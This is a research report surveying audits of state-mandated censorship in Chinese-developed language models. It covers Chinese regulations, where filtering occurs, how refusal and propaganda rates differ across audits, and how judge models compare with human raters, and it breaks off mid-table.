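# Auditing state-mandated censorship in Chinese-developed language models across models and judges

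## What counts as censorship in a language model, and what does Chinese law require?

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer written questions. Several of the most widely used come from companies in mainland China, including DeepSeek's models, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi. People who ask these models about the killings in Beijing in June 1989, the status of Taiwan or the detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang often get a refusal, a change of subject or the government's account. Researchers measure this with audits, in which they put the same questions to models from several developers and compare the answers. An audit can produce thousands of answers, so researchers usually have another language model label them.

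In this report, a Chinese-developed model is one built by a company or laboratory based in mainland China, regardless of who runs it. Many are open-weight models, meaning the developer publishes the parameters (the numbers that training produces) and anyone can download, run and alter them. A copy of Qwen on a server in Frankfurt is still Chinese-developed, even if no Chinese company is involved with the server.

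In this report, censorship means that a model, or the service around it, withholds or distorts an answer on a subject that the Chinese state is known to censor. A sensitive prompt is a question on such a subject. A refusal alone is not evidence of political censorship, because every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as requests for instructions to build a bomb. The definition applies whatever the cause, which could be a legal order, the text the model was trained on, or both.

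### What the rules require

The main legal text is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, issued in July 2023 by seven Chinese central government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Article 4 requires providers and users of generative AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve virtues that includes patriotism and harmony. It also prohibits content that incites subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, incites separatism, undermines national unity and social stability, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or spreads "fake and harmful information".

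The list names no event, person or place, not even Tiananmen or Taiwan. Companies have to work out for themselves which answers would harm the nation's image, presumably from long experience of what regulators punish elsewhere on the Chinese internet. The same article calls for measures to make generated content more accurate, and Article 7 calls for truer and more objective training data. The Measures contain no rule for cases where an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

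Article 2 limits the Measures to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Article 22 counts access through an API, which lets other software query the model, as a service. The Measures do not specifically address publishing a model's weights. On the face of the text, a laboratory that only uploads weights for others to download is not providing a service, but it becomes a provider once it opens a chat app to mainland users. In practice, the large developers both publish weights and run such apps.

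Other rules may soon apply to the weights themselves. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. 玉渊谭天, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, described near-automatic licences for open-source releases in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026). It listed the main concerns as data security, sensitive uses and computing infrastructure, and did not include political content. Two months earlier, Webster had argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing plainly has the power to stop weight releases but had so far let them continue.

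Article 17 requires a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before release. Yu (2024), in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, counted 40 approved models and applications early that year. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had been filed, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that call an already filed model had completed a lighter registration with local offices.

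The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out the technical content of the review. It is formally a recommended standard, but it supports the filing process, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft it. It lists 31 risks, and the first eight closely follow the prohibitions in Article 4. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and updates it monthly. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions from it, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be free of all 31 risks. This threshold applies to the model's own output, before any external filtering.

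The reference methods in the standard's appendix add two tests of refusal. A model must decline at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot pass by having its model refuse everything political. For many political questions, the model passes by giving a fluent, substantive answer that avoids the listed risks, and an audit that counts only refusals would miss any slant in that answer. It is uncertain how strictly officials apply these rules, and the standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that its more stringent measures are enforceable.

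Some political testing has no legal force. The China Media Project reported in 2025 that DeepSeek, Alibaba and other developers publish scores on C-Eval and CMMLU, two collections of exam questions that seem to come from university researchers rather than regulators. Both contain sections on Party ideology. In one question, the correct answer is that Hong Kong's high degree of autonomy comes only from authorisation by the central government. ChatGPT outscored a model from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI on the ideology sections, so a high score there shows that a model can identify the Party line but doesn't show that it will repeat it to users.

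### Where censorship can sit

Censorship can enter at three points, and the earliest is the training data. A model cannot describe an event that is missing from its training data. The Standardization Administration of China tells providers to reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", and then to filter what they collect. But Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* that the volume of text makes it effectively impossible to remove every objectionable passage. A model can also produce a forbidden statement by accident.

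Post-training is the training after the first pass over large text collections, in which the developer shapes how the model answers, for instance by rewarding some replies over others. Under Article 14 of the Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it and correct the model through further training of this kind. The effects of post-training are stored in the model's parameters, so every downloaded copy includes them. Webster writes of "some degree of political discipline built into the weights themselves at release".

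The last point where censorship can occur is outside the model. A company that hosts a chat service can screen the user's question, the web pages the service retrieves, and the answer as it appears. Ablove and colleagues studied these filters in five Chinese services in March 2025. They wrote 80 questions with three specialists on Chinese information controls, put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran all 240 versions five times on every service. A script typed the questions into the ordinary web page while the researchers decrypted the traffic between browser and server to compare what the server sent with what the user saw.

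| Service (company) | Question versions blocked at least once, of 240 | Stage with most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat (Baidu) | 186 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek (DeepSeek) | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 14 | Input (89%) |

Input filters were almost perfectly consistent. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question at this stage, it did so in all five runs, and all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both Chinese scripts. Output filters were much less consistent. Of the 349 question versions that triggered an output block, only 29 triggered one in every run. This is expected because an output filter reacts to the model's wording, which changes from run to run. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also ended some exchanges after the web search but before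 the answer.

In one case, the researchers asked Qwen who leads China. The model gave a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, and the server sent it, but the service discarded the answer and displayed a connection error and a content warning instead.

An audit of downloaded weights and an audit of an app therefore measure different things. Downloaded weights carry only the effects of training data and post-training; Ablove and colleagues note that the open versions lack the hosted filters. Auditing the weights can show what a foreign company gets when it builds a product on Qwen, and others can repeat the audit years later on the same file. An app audit records what a user of that service sees in a given week, including the effects of filters, web search and hidden instructions, all of which the company can change at any time. An audit through the developer's own API falls between the two, since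 the host may or may not screen the traffic.

An app may block a question that its model would answer, or an app that appears uncensored may run on a model with a strong slant. Yu compared models on the open platform Hugging Face with their Chinese-hosted versions. Asked in Chinese about the rule of law, Baichuan's open version described political interference in the legal system, while its web version said that Chinese courts work free of interference. DeepSeek's answers followed the official line in both versions. Yu used only seven statements and a few open questions, and different model versions could account for part of the difference, but the DeepSeek result is hard to explain by a keyword filter.

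Article 2 covers services offered to the public in mainland China, but the services' input filters also apply to users elsewhere. In February 2025, before their main measurements, Ablove and colleagues tested the services from public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan and found the filters just as consistent there.

### Four kinds of answer

Auditors need categories for models' answers, and the question "What happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989?" is enough to separate them. Student-led protesters had occupied the square for weeks that spring. On the night of 3 June and into the next morning, the army fired on civilians as it forced its way through Beijing to clear the square. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to several thousand. The Chinese government says it ended political turmoil. The four answers below are illustrations, not model output.

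| Type | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't discuss this topic. Let's talk about something else." |
| Evasion | "Tiananmen Square is among the largest city squares in the world. It lies south of the Forbidden City and draws many visitors in June." |
| State-aligned framing | "In 1989 the government took decisive measures to end political turmoil in Beijing. Order returned, and decades of rapid growth followed." |
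| Plain falsehood | "The students left after talks with officials, and nobody in Beijing was hurt." |

A refusal openly declines to give any substance, so the reader knows that something is missing. An evasive answer is polite and fluent but does not address the question. State-aligned framing advances the official account, whether or not it also contains facts. Much of the example in the table is accurate, since the government did act and growth did follow, but it is slanted because it uses the word "turmoil" and omits the deaths. A plain falsehood contradicts the record, so a checker can identify it without judging the framing.

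Real answers do not always fit a single category. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen why Qin Gang, the foreign minister Beijing removed in 2023, had lost his post. One of the five answers denied that he had been dismissed and described a "normal cadre rotation", which is both a falsehood and state-aligned framing. The other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. A falsehood can also come from ignorance, especially in a small model, so it does not by itself establish censorship. An apparent refusal may also come from a separate filter rather than the model. DeepSeek's input filter gave no warning, and only the network traffic distinguished its blocks from the model's own refusals.

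### How an audit runs

An audit starts with a fixed list of sensitive prompts, often in both Chinese and English. A careful auditor adds questions of the same form on subjects that Beijing does not censor, such as a massacre in another country, to separate political avoidance from a general reluctance to discuss violence. The auditor then gives the whole list to several models, some Chinese-developed and some not, because a refusal rate is hard to interpret without others for comparison. The auditor should also ask each question more than once. A single query to Qwen about Qin Gang would have missed the "cadre rotation" answer about four times in five.

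The answers then go to a judge, a language model that labels other models' answers under written instructions. These instructions, called the rubric, define the categories, usually with examples, and should specify how to label an answer that fits two of them. Because the judge is itself some developer's product and can be wrong, human raters label a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's labels. Precision and recall measure how well the two sets of labels match. Precision is the share of answers flagged by the judge that the raters also flag, and recall is the share of answers flagged by the raters that the judge also flags. If the judge flags 100 answers as state-aligned and the raters agree on 90 of them but flag 180 in all, precision is 90 percent and recall is only 50 percent, because the judge missed half of the answers the raters flagged.

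## How often do Chinese-developed models refuse, evade or repeat official positions?

Across the audits, Chinese-developed models as a group refuse, evade or repeat official positions more often than models from elsewhere, but the reported rates vary widely. Published failure rates for DeepSeek's models alone run from 5 to 98 percent. Some of that range reflects real differences between versions and between languages, as these models usually answer more freely in English than in Chinese. Much of it comes from how auditors chose their questions and what they counted as a failure.

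### Refusals and wrong answers

In the best-documented comparison, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan of Stanford University and Xu Xu of Princeton University put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. Four were Chinese-developed: Baichuan's model, ChatGLM, Baidu's Ernie Bot and DeepSeek. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT. DeepSeek and GPT-4o date from 2025 and the rest from 2023.

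The questions come from three records of what the Chinese state suppresses: events for which earlier studies found censors deleting social media posts, events in Human Rights Watch's China reports from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government blocked individually before it banned the whole edition in 2015. None of these records depends on how a language model behaves, so the selection does not favour or penalise any developer. Thirty of the 145 questions cover less sensitive topics, where Beijing allows discussion or publicises its own account. The researchers picked these by judgement, then checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information about them.

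The researchers asked each model the full list of questions in 100 separate conversations, shuffling the order each time, though Ernie Bot allowed fewer. They counted refusals without a judge, by searching short answers for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot". This method agreed with human and machine labels more than 90 percent of the time. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8 percent. The Chinese-developed models also gave shorter answers on average, even excluding refusals.

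Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it missed the key components of the correct one. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. DeepSeek had the highest rate of completely inaccurate answers, around 22 percent. Baichuan's model and ChatGLM had the lowest rates among the Chinese-developed models, about 8 percent, which is within the GPT models' range of 6 to 10 percent. Only DeepSeek's rate clearly stands out, because the accuracy labels matched human judgements only 83 percent of the time. Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the questions, so refusals evidently did not count as inaccurate, and a model that refuses most sensitive questions has few chances to give an inaccurate answer.

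The researchers sorted the inaccurate answers into three patterns:

- **Refutation** disputes the premise of the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one model replied that no official information in China identified him as an activist, and added that everyone should obey the law.
- **Avoidance** leaves out the key facts. Asked about internet censorship, a model said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.
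- **Fabrication** replaces the facts with invented ones. One model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

Avoidance covers both evasion and state-aligned framing, while fabrication covers false statements. The answer that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist is hard to interpret, because no Chinese official claims this. A model that had seen little about him in training could have guessed the same answer, and the researchers accept that some inaccuracies arise this way.

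On the 30 less sensitive questions, the two groups of models refused at much more similar rates and gave answers of similar length. General caution or poor Chinese-language ability would have widened the gap on these questions too. The filtering can still affect ordinary requests. For example, DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

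Pan owns shares in Google, Amazon and Nvidia, and Xu owns shares in Microsoft. They disclose this and say it did not affect the study. They published their questions and data, so others can repeat the test.

In October 2026, the company Interpretic AI put Pan and Xu's questions, in Chinese, to a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. A judge labelled 98 of the 113 answers on sensitive subjects (87 percent) as censored. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (anoni.net community, 2026) points out that Interpretic named neither the judge nor any human check, and that it released an altered Qwen along with the result. Interpretic must also have classified the questions slightly differently, since Pan and Xu's split leaves 115 sensitive ones. The 87 percent is not comparable with DeepSeek's 36 percent, because Interpretic's judge could count fluent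 but slanted answers as censored, while a keyword search for refusals would miss them.

### How the choice of questions sets the rate

In January 2025 the security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek and concluded that it adhered strictly to Communist Party restrictions (The Washington Times, 2025). In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) also tested a US model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, on a public list of 1,156 prompts on Chinese subjects, presumably the same list. It declined about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting, so an ordinary safety refusal would have counted as political censorship.

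The researchers therefore built their own list for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They distinguished global censorship, where R1 and the comparison models all refuse, from local censorship, where only R1 refuses. They derived 96 categories of people, events and topics from 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet and been archived by China Digital Times, an independent monitoring site. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about these categories, and the researchers extracted many more from public collections of Twitter and Reddit posts.

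The researchers then dropped any question that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe. They gave the rest to R1 and kept only the questions it censored, which left about 10,030 in English. Because of these filters, R1's censorship rate on the list is 100 percent, and none of the three comparison models flags any of the questions as unsafe. The list is therefore useful for studying how R1 censors questions but not for estimating how often it does.

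The list would also be a poor basis for comparing later models with R1. R1's answers vary between runs, so the list includes questions that R1 happened to censor in one run. A successor that censored just as much overall, but not exactly the same questions, would score below 100 percent and appear to censor less.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of R1's censorship rate before the second filter. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions, and about 1,030 of them are in the final list, where they make up 10.3 percent of the total. R1 must therefore have censored nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's questions. That is a high rate for questions in English, even on subjects chosen for their sensitivity.

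Of the R1 answers that Naseh and colleagues counted as censored, only 2.7 percent were explicit refusals. The other 97.3 percent were stock replies praising China or its policies. When asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 answered that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times and predicted complete reunification under the Party's leadership. An auditor who counted only refusals would have reported just 2.7 percent of these answers as censored.

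The researchers found this behaviour in copies of R1 that ran locally, so filters on DeepSeek's servers cannot explain it. They believed R1 was the first model to carry political censorship in its downloadable form. But Yu's 2024 comparison had already found DeepSeek's open version following the official line, so the behaviour probably predates R1.

A model can also pass on censorship through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Naseh and colleagues examined this in the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. More recently, the German AI company Aleph Alpha found the party line in 17 percent of answers from Nemotron Cascade 2, a model from the US company Nvidia, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). Aleph Alpha blames the roughly 3,500 examples, out of 9.3 million in the model's later training,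 that DeepSeek and Qwen models generated. So few examples could have had this effect if they were concentrated on political subjects, but confirming that they did would require training a second model without them.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, chose difficult cases in a different way. It tested whether five Chinese-developed models would correct ten false claims from state-affiliated Chinese media. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that they failed 60 percent of the time in English and 67 percent in Mandarin, counting both wrong and evasive answers. NewsGuard tested ten Western models on only two of the ten claims, and nearly all of them corrected both. The audit is weak evidence about the size of the gap because it used so few claims and gave each group a different test. It does show how the Chinese-developed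 models handle false claims already in circulation. For instance, Qwen said that Taiwanese voters had not received notices before a recall vote, although the election commission had said otherwise.

### Official positions in place of answers

SpeechMap, a non-profit project, put 50 China-sensitive questions to several Chinese-developed models in English, Chinese and, as a control, Finnish. Its judge labelled each answer complete, evasive or a denial (a flat refusal). In Chinese, DeepSeek's December 2024 V3 model gave complete answers to 52 percent of the questions. The figure fell to 30 percent for R1 a month later and to 2 percent, or one question, for R1-0528, the May 2025 update.

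The China Media Project examined these answers and found that few of the failures were refusals to answer. The first R1 usually answered at length but slanted its answers by withholding facts or avoiding certain terms. R1-0528 recited official slogans, including one about China's "building of a community of shared destiny for mankind". SpeechMap's judge labelled such answers evasive, although many are better described as state-aligned framing. In English, R1-0528 remained relatively open and was slightly more forthcoming than the first R1.

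This result differs from the *R1dacted* figures, in which R1 censored nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's English questions. The two teams used different questions and may have run the model differently, and either could explain the gap. Neither study alone is a sound basis for quoting a single English-language rate for R1.

US government tests support the finding about R1-0528. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, measures the share of Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. In *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, the Moonshot AI model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the talking points in Chinese and 7 percent in English. In Chinese, it scored about the same as R1-0528, which CAISI calls the most censored Chinese-developed model it has tested.

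CAISI had tested DeepSeek earlier that year with 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS's *Study Flags Security Gaps and CCP Alignment in Chinese DeepSeek AI Models*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as US models did. In absolute terms, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with 12 percent of the misleading talking points in Chinese and 5 percent in English, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the US models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI later enlarged its set of questions and talking points, so the 12 percent for V3.1 and the 26 percent for Kimi are not directly comparable.

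CAISI evaluates Chinese frontier models under a political mandate from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the commerce secretary announced its DeepSeek results with the words "American AI dominates". Its two assessments of newer Chinese models do not test political content. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) covers capability and cost, and its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers hacking skills.

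Two companies published tests of current models in autumn 2026. One of them, Aleph Alpha, released results on 28 September for 967 hand-picked questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan, Xinjiang and internet censorship. Its automated judge separated balanced explanations from answers that repeated the party position, evaded or refused. Jarvis AI reports that six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers to between 17 and 41 percent of the questions, compared with 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92 percent for Mistral Small. The best Chinese-developed model should therefore be compared with 70 or 92 percent rather than 100, since even Claude failed this standard on three questions in ten. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign models, so it gains if buyers distrust the Chinese ones, but it did publish its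 method and sample answers.

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks language models, published *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) on 12 October. It describes a test with hundreds of open-ended questions in English, Russian, Spanish and both Chinese scripts, with each answer scored from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). DeepSeek's latest model often refused to answer political questions. Other recent Chinese-developed models rarely refused and often endorsed official positions instead, though some were openly critical. Asked in English whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash began with "Yes" and described extensive documentation by the United Nations and others.

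Vals AI counts an answer as pro-China if it agrees with official positions, portrays the Chinese government favourably from a "Western liberal-democratic perspective", or sides with government authority on a question of values. The answer does not have to be false or misleading, so a correct statement that matches Beijing's position could raise a model's score.

The score also depends on how a model is used. When Ozerov told models that a company in the United States had deployed them, most leaned less towards China. Chinese-developed models usually became less pro-China inside a coding-agent program, which lets a model carry out multi-step tasks. Forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially. In that format, models also reasoned more often about which answer the tester expected. A multiple-choice audit may therefore be a poor guide to what a model writes in normal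 use.

### Why the rates range so widely

Most of these audits report a percentage, but the percentages measure different things. The table converts them to failure rates where possible.

| Auditor | Questions | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | 145, from records of Chinese censorship | Short answers with a refusal phrase | DeepSeek 36% in Chinese |
| Interpretic AI | 113 of the same questions | Answers its judge labelled censored | Qwen3.8-27B 87% in Chinese |
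| Naseh and colleagues | About 10,030 that R1 had censored | Refusals and stock official replies | R1 100%, by construction |
| SpeechMap | 50 on China-sensitive subjects | Answers not labelled complete | R1 70%, R1-0528 98% in Chinese |
| CAISI | 190 on history and politics | Misleading party talking points the model agreed with | DeepSeek V3.1 12% in Chinese, 5% in English |
| Aleph Alpha | 967, hand-picked | Answers not labelled balanced | Six Chinese-developed models 59–83%, Claude Sonnet 5 30% |
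| NewsGuard | Ten false claims from state-affiliated media | Claims repeated or not corrected | Five Chinese-developed models 60% in English, 67% in Mandarin |

If a model answers a question about June 1989 by saying that the government took decisive measures to end political turmoil, after which the economy grew, the answer would not count as a refusal, because it contains no apology and no "I cannot". SpeechMap's judge would probably label it evasive, since it leaves out what happened. Aleph Alpha's judge would probably count it as the party position. "Not refused" is a weaker standard than "complete", which requires enough information to answer the question. "Balanced" is stricter still, because it also depends on how the model presents that information. An answer that reports the deaths and then justifies them can be complete without being balanced.

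CAISI's score uses a different denominator. It is the share of a question's talking points that a model accepts, averaged across questions. If each question had four talking points and a model repeated one in every answer, it would score 25 percent even though every answer contained official messaging. A bare refusal presumably scores zero because it accepts no talking points, so a developer could improve its model's score by making it refuse more often.

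The way refusals are scored can reverse a result. Ozerov's chart lets the reader score a refusal as 0 or +1, or leave it out. A model that refuses 60 of 100 questions, criticises China in 30 answers and endorses an official position in 10 would average −0.2 if refusals count as 0, −0.5 if they are left out and +0.4 if they count as +1. It would look critical of China under the first two options and pro-China under the third. The choice matters most for DeepSeek, whose latest model refuses far more often than its Chinese rivals.

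Commercial audits add another source of variation, because each company tends to write its own questions. Hirundo, which sells repairs for open-weight models, asked one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models 500 of its own questions and reported that 46.6 percent of the answers contained censorship, bias or propaganda. The anoni.net community notes that no outsider had replicated this result or Interpretic's by the start of November 2026. Both companies reported these rates as the "before" figures for their own altered models, so a high starting rate makes their products look better. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) reports more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen and names Airbnb and Uber among its users, so the potential market for such alterations is large.

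### Questions about other countries

Chinese official positions also appear in answers about other countries. For *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked models about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities outside China. Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about one in three answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about one in four. Some answers left out the other country altogether. CEIAS concludes that the topic triggers this behaviour, whichever country the question names.

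Other testers saw the same thing. When the China Media Project asked R1-0528 in Chinese about Donald Trump's grievances against Harvard University, the model answered that China does not comment on the domestic affairs of the United States. It gave a detailed reply to the same question in English. In Aleph Alpha's test, Qwen 3.6 described censorship in the United States in a fairly balanced way, then defended China's management of the internet without being asked. Jarvis AI reported that most answers to general questions unrelated to China were balanced, so the effect seems limited to certain political topics.

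An audit that asks only about China would miss these answers. They also make questions about foreign events less reliable as a neutral comparison. If a model recites Beijing's principles when asked about a massacre in another country, the gap between its answers to the China questions and the comparison questions will understate the censorship.

### Differences between Chinese developers

Chinese law applies to all of these companies, but their models behave quite differently. In Pan and Xu's test, Baichuan's model refused six times as often as ChatGLM. ChatGLM's lower refusal rate could reflect its academic origins or its release date, since the version they used came out before the *Interim Measures* took effect in August 2023. The app filters that Ablove and colleagues measured differed even more, with Baidu's the strictest and ByteDance's the loosest.

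The current models that Vals AI tested also vary widely in pro-China lean, and Ozerov appears to list them from most to least. DeepSeek's old R1 comes first, followed by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, Tencent's Hy4 Preview and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Pro comes much lower, below Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Solar Pro 4, a South Korean model, ranks above the Chinese-developed MiniMax M3. If the list is in that order, country of origin doesn't reliably predict a single model's lean, although Chinese-developed models cluster near the top.

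Models from different developers also fail in different ways. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. Users can see that it has refused, but someone who knows little about the subject may mistake an endorsement of the official position for a neutral answer.

A company's models also change over time, so its name does not reliably predict how they will answer. DeepSeek's complete answers in Chinese to SpeechMap's questions fell from 26 to one within six months. The China Media Project suggests that this tightening resulted from official attention after the company's success. It notes that the international version of Manus, an AI agent from a less prominent Chinese company, freely discussed Tiananmen and criticism of Xi Jinping. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence is circumstantial.

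The models differ least on territory. All five in NewsGuard's audit took Beijing's side on Sandy Cay, a reef in the South China Sea, and left out the Philippine position. Both versions of R1 gave stock replies about Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian-administered region that China claims, even in English. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on Taiwan's sovereignty and found particularly severe problems in the Chinese-developed ones, including complete refusals and open repetition of Communist Party narratives. Ozerov found some of this language outside China too. OpenAI's newest image model was among those that inserted official terms implying Taiwan belongs to China when given routine tasks that were only loosely political.

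## What does a judge model miss when it labels propaganda?

Several of these audits relied on a judge model, and Interpretic AI published no human check of its judge. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a detailed one. Two judges, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, each labelled all 21,708 answers in the audit, and three human experts labelled 200 of the same answers. When a judge flagged an answer as state-aligned, the experts usually agreed, but each judge missed more than half of the answers that most of the experts flagged.

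### The audit

The study tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers collected 200 photographs on subjects such as the 1989 protests, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. They classed 155 as highly sensitive because their subjects have a record of censorship or suppression. The other 45, including the standard portrait of Mao Zedong, served as controls. For each photograph, the researchers listed the facts a faithful answer should contain.

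Seven of the nine models were Chinese-developed: four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, plus GLM-4.6V-Flash, InternVL3 and MiniCPM-V 2.6. The other two were Pixtral, from the French company Mistral, and Meta's Llama 3.2. All nine are small open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

In the main task, the models described each photograph with no hint that politics was involved. For 52 subjects, such as the Hong Kong activist Agnes Chow, they also answered a question that gave the name but no picture. In the last task, they described seven versions of each of 14 images, from the original down to a silhouette. Every model did every task in Chinese and in English, three times each.

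### How the rubric defines framing

The rubric covers six properties of an answer. The judge model labels whether the answer is a refusal, gives the expected facts correctly, describes the visible scene accurately, contains state-aligned framing, and is in the language of the question. A program measures the sixth, length.

Refusal and framing are separate labels, so an answer can receive both. Qwen3-VL refused to describe a photograph of the protest banners that hung from Beijing's Sitong Bridge in October 2022. It then called them "illegal political propaganda" and urged people to report such material to the authorities.

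To label an answer as state-aligned, the judge must find at least one of three strategies, and the wording must consistently favour the official account:

- **Endorsement** repeats official slogans or official labels for critics. Qwen3.5 wrote that the government acts lawfully against people who try to split the country.
- **Substitution** replaces a sensitive subject with a harmless one, or a plain term with a softer one. Qwen2-VL described tanks near Tiananmen Square in June 1989 as a military parade with a sense of "national pride".
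- **Deflection** moves the blame elsewhere or gives false balance to documented events. Qwen3.5 said that foreign forces had manufactured the idea of re-education camps in Xinjiang.

The strategies overlap. Qwen2.5-VL called the flag at Taiwan's 2024 presidential inauguration "a flag of Taiwan Province", and Yang and colleagues cite this phrase as substitution in one place and as endorsement in another.

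Under the judge's instructions, a statement does not count as framing merely because it matches an official position. Calling documented detention "vocational training" counts, but reporting that someone was "convicted of inciting subversion" does not. This definition is narrower than the Vals AI test, in which a correct statement could raise a model's pro-China score.

Under the rubric, a slanted answer is state-aligned even if it also contains accurate facts. For example, when shown a march in memory of Tibetans who had burned themselves to death in protest, Qwen3.5 accurately described the placards and scarves for about 900 characters. It then blamed the deaths on the "Dalai clique" and called the march separatist propaganda.

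When a judge flags an answer, it must quote the offending words so that readers can check the label. Propaganda the judge misses comes with no quotation, and people can find it only by reading the unflagged answers.

### What the labels show

Unless stated otherwise, these results use Opus's labels. Opus flagged 10.9 percent of all answers as state-aligned and 4.1 percent as refusals. It also found that 84.7 percent of answers lacked some expected facts or got them wrong, often by leaving out the historical context. The two non-Chinese models had these problems slightly more often than the Chinese-developed ones, so missing facts alone are a poor measure of censorship in models this small.

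Opus flagged 16.0 percent of answers to Chinese questions and 5.9 percent of answers to English ones. Under both judges, the rate was higher in Chinese for all nine models, including Pixtral and Llama. Refusals were slightly less common in Chinese.

Chinese-developed models also had a higher rate than the other two, 12.9 percent against 4.0 percent. The gap was 12.5 percentage points on highly sensitive photographs (18.4 against 5.9 percent) and about 3 points on the controls (3.5 against 0.4 percent). Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that the difference is political, since a general difference in ability or training text should affect harmless subjects too.

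That conclusion depends on measuring the gap in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap is larger on the controls, at almost ten to one, compared with three to one on the sensitive photographs. But the control ratio is based on only two flagged answers from the non-Chinese models, so it means very little. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the gap in points also widens on sensitive photographs, but by only half as much, and the result is not statistically significant. The evidence on topic is weaker than the evidence on language.

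The type of task mattered even more:

| Task | Answers | State-aligned framing | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe one of 200 photographs | 10,800 | 8.8% | 0.9% |
| Describe a photograph of one of 52 subjects | 2,808 | 9.8% | 1.4% |
| Answer about the same subjects by name, without a picture | 2,808 | 36.5% | 25.0% |
| Describe seven versions of 14 images | 5,292 | 2.2% | 1.2% |

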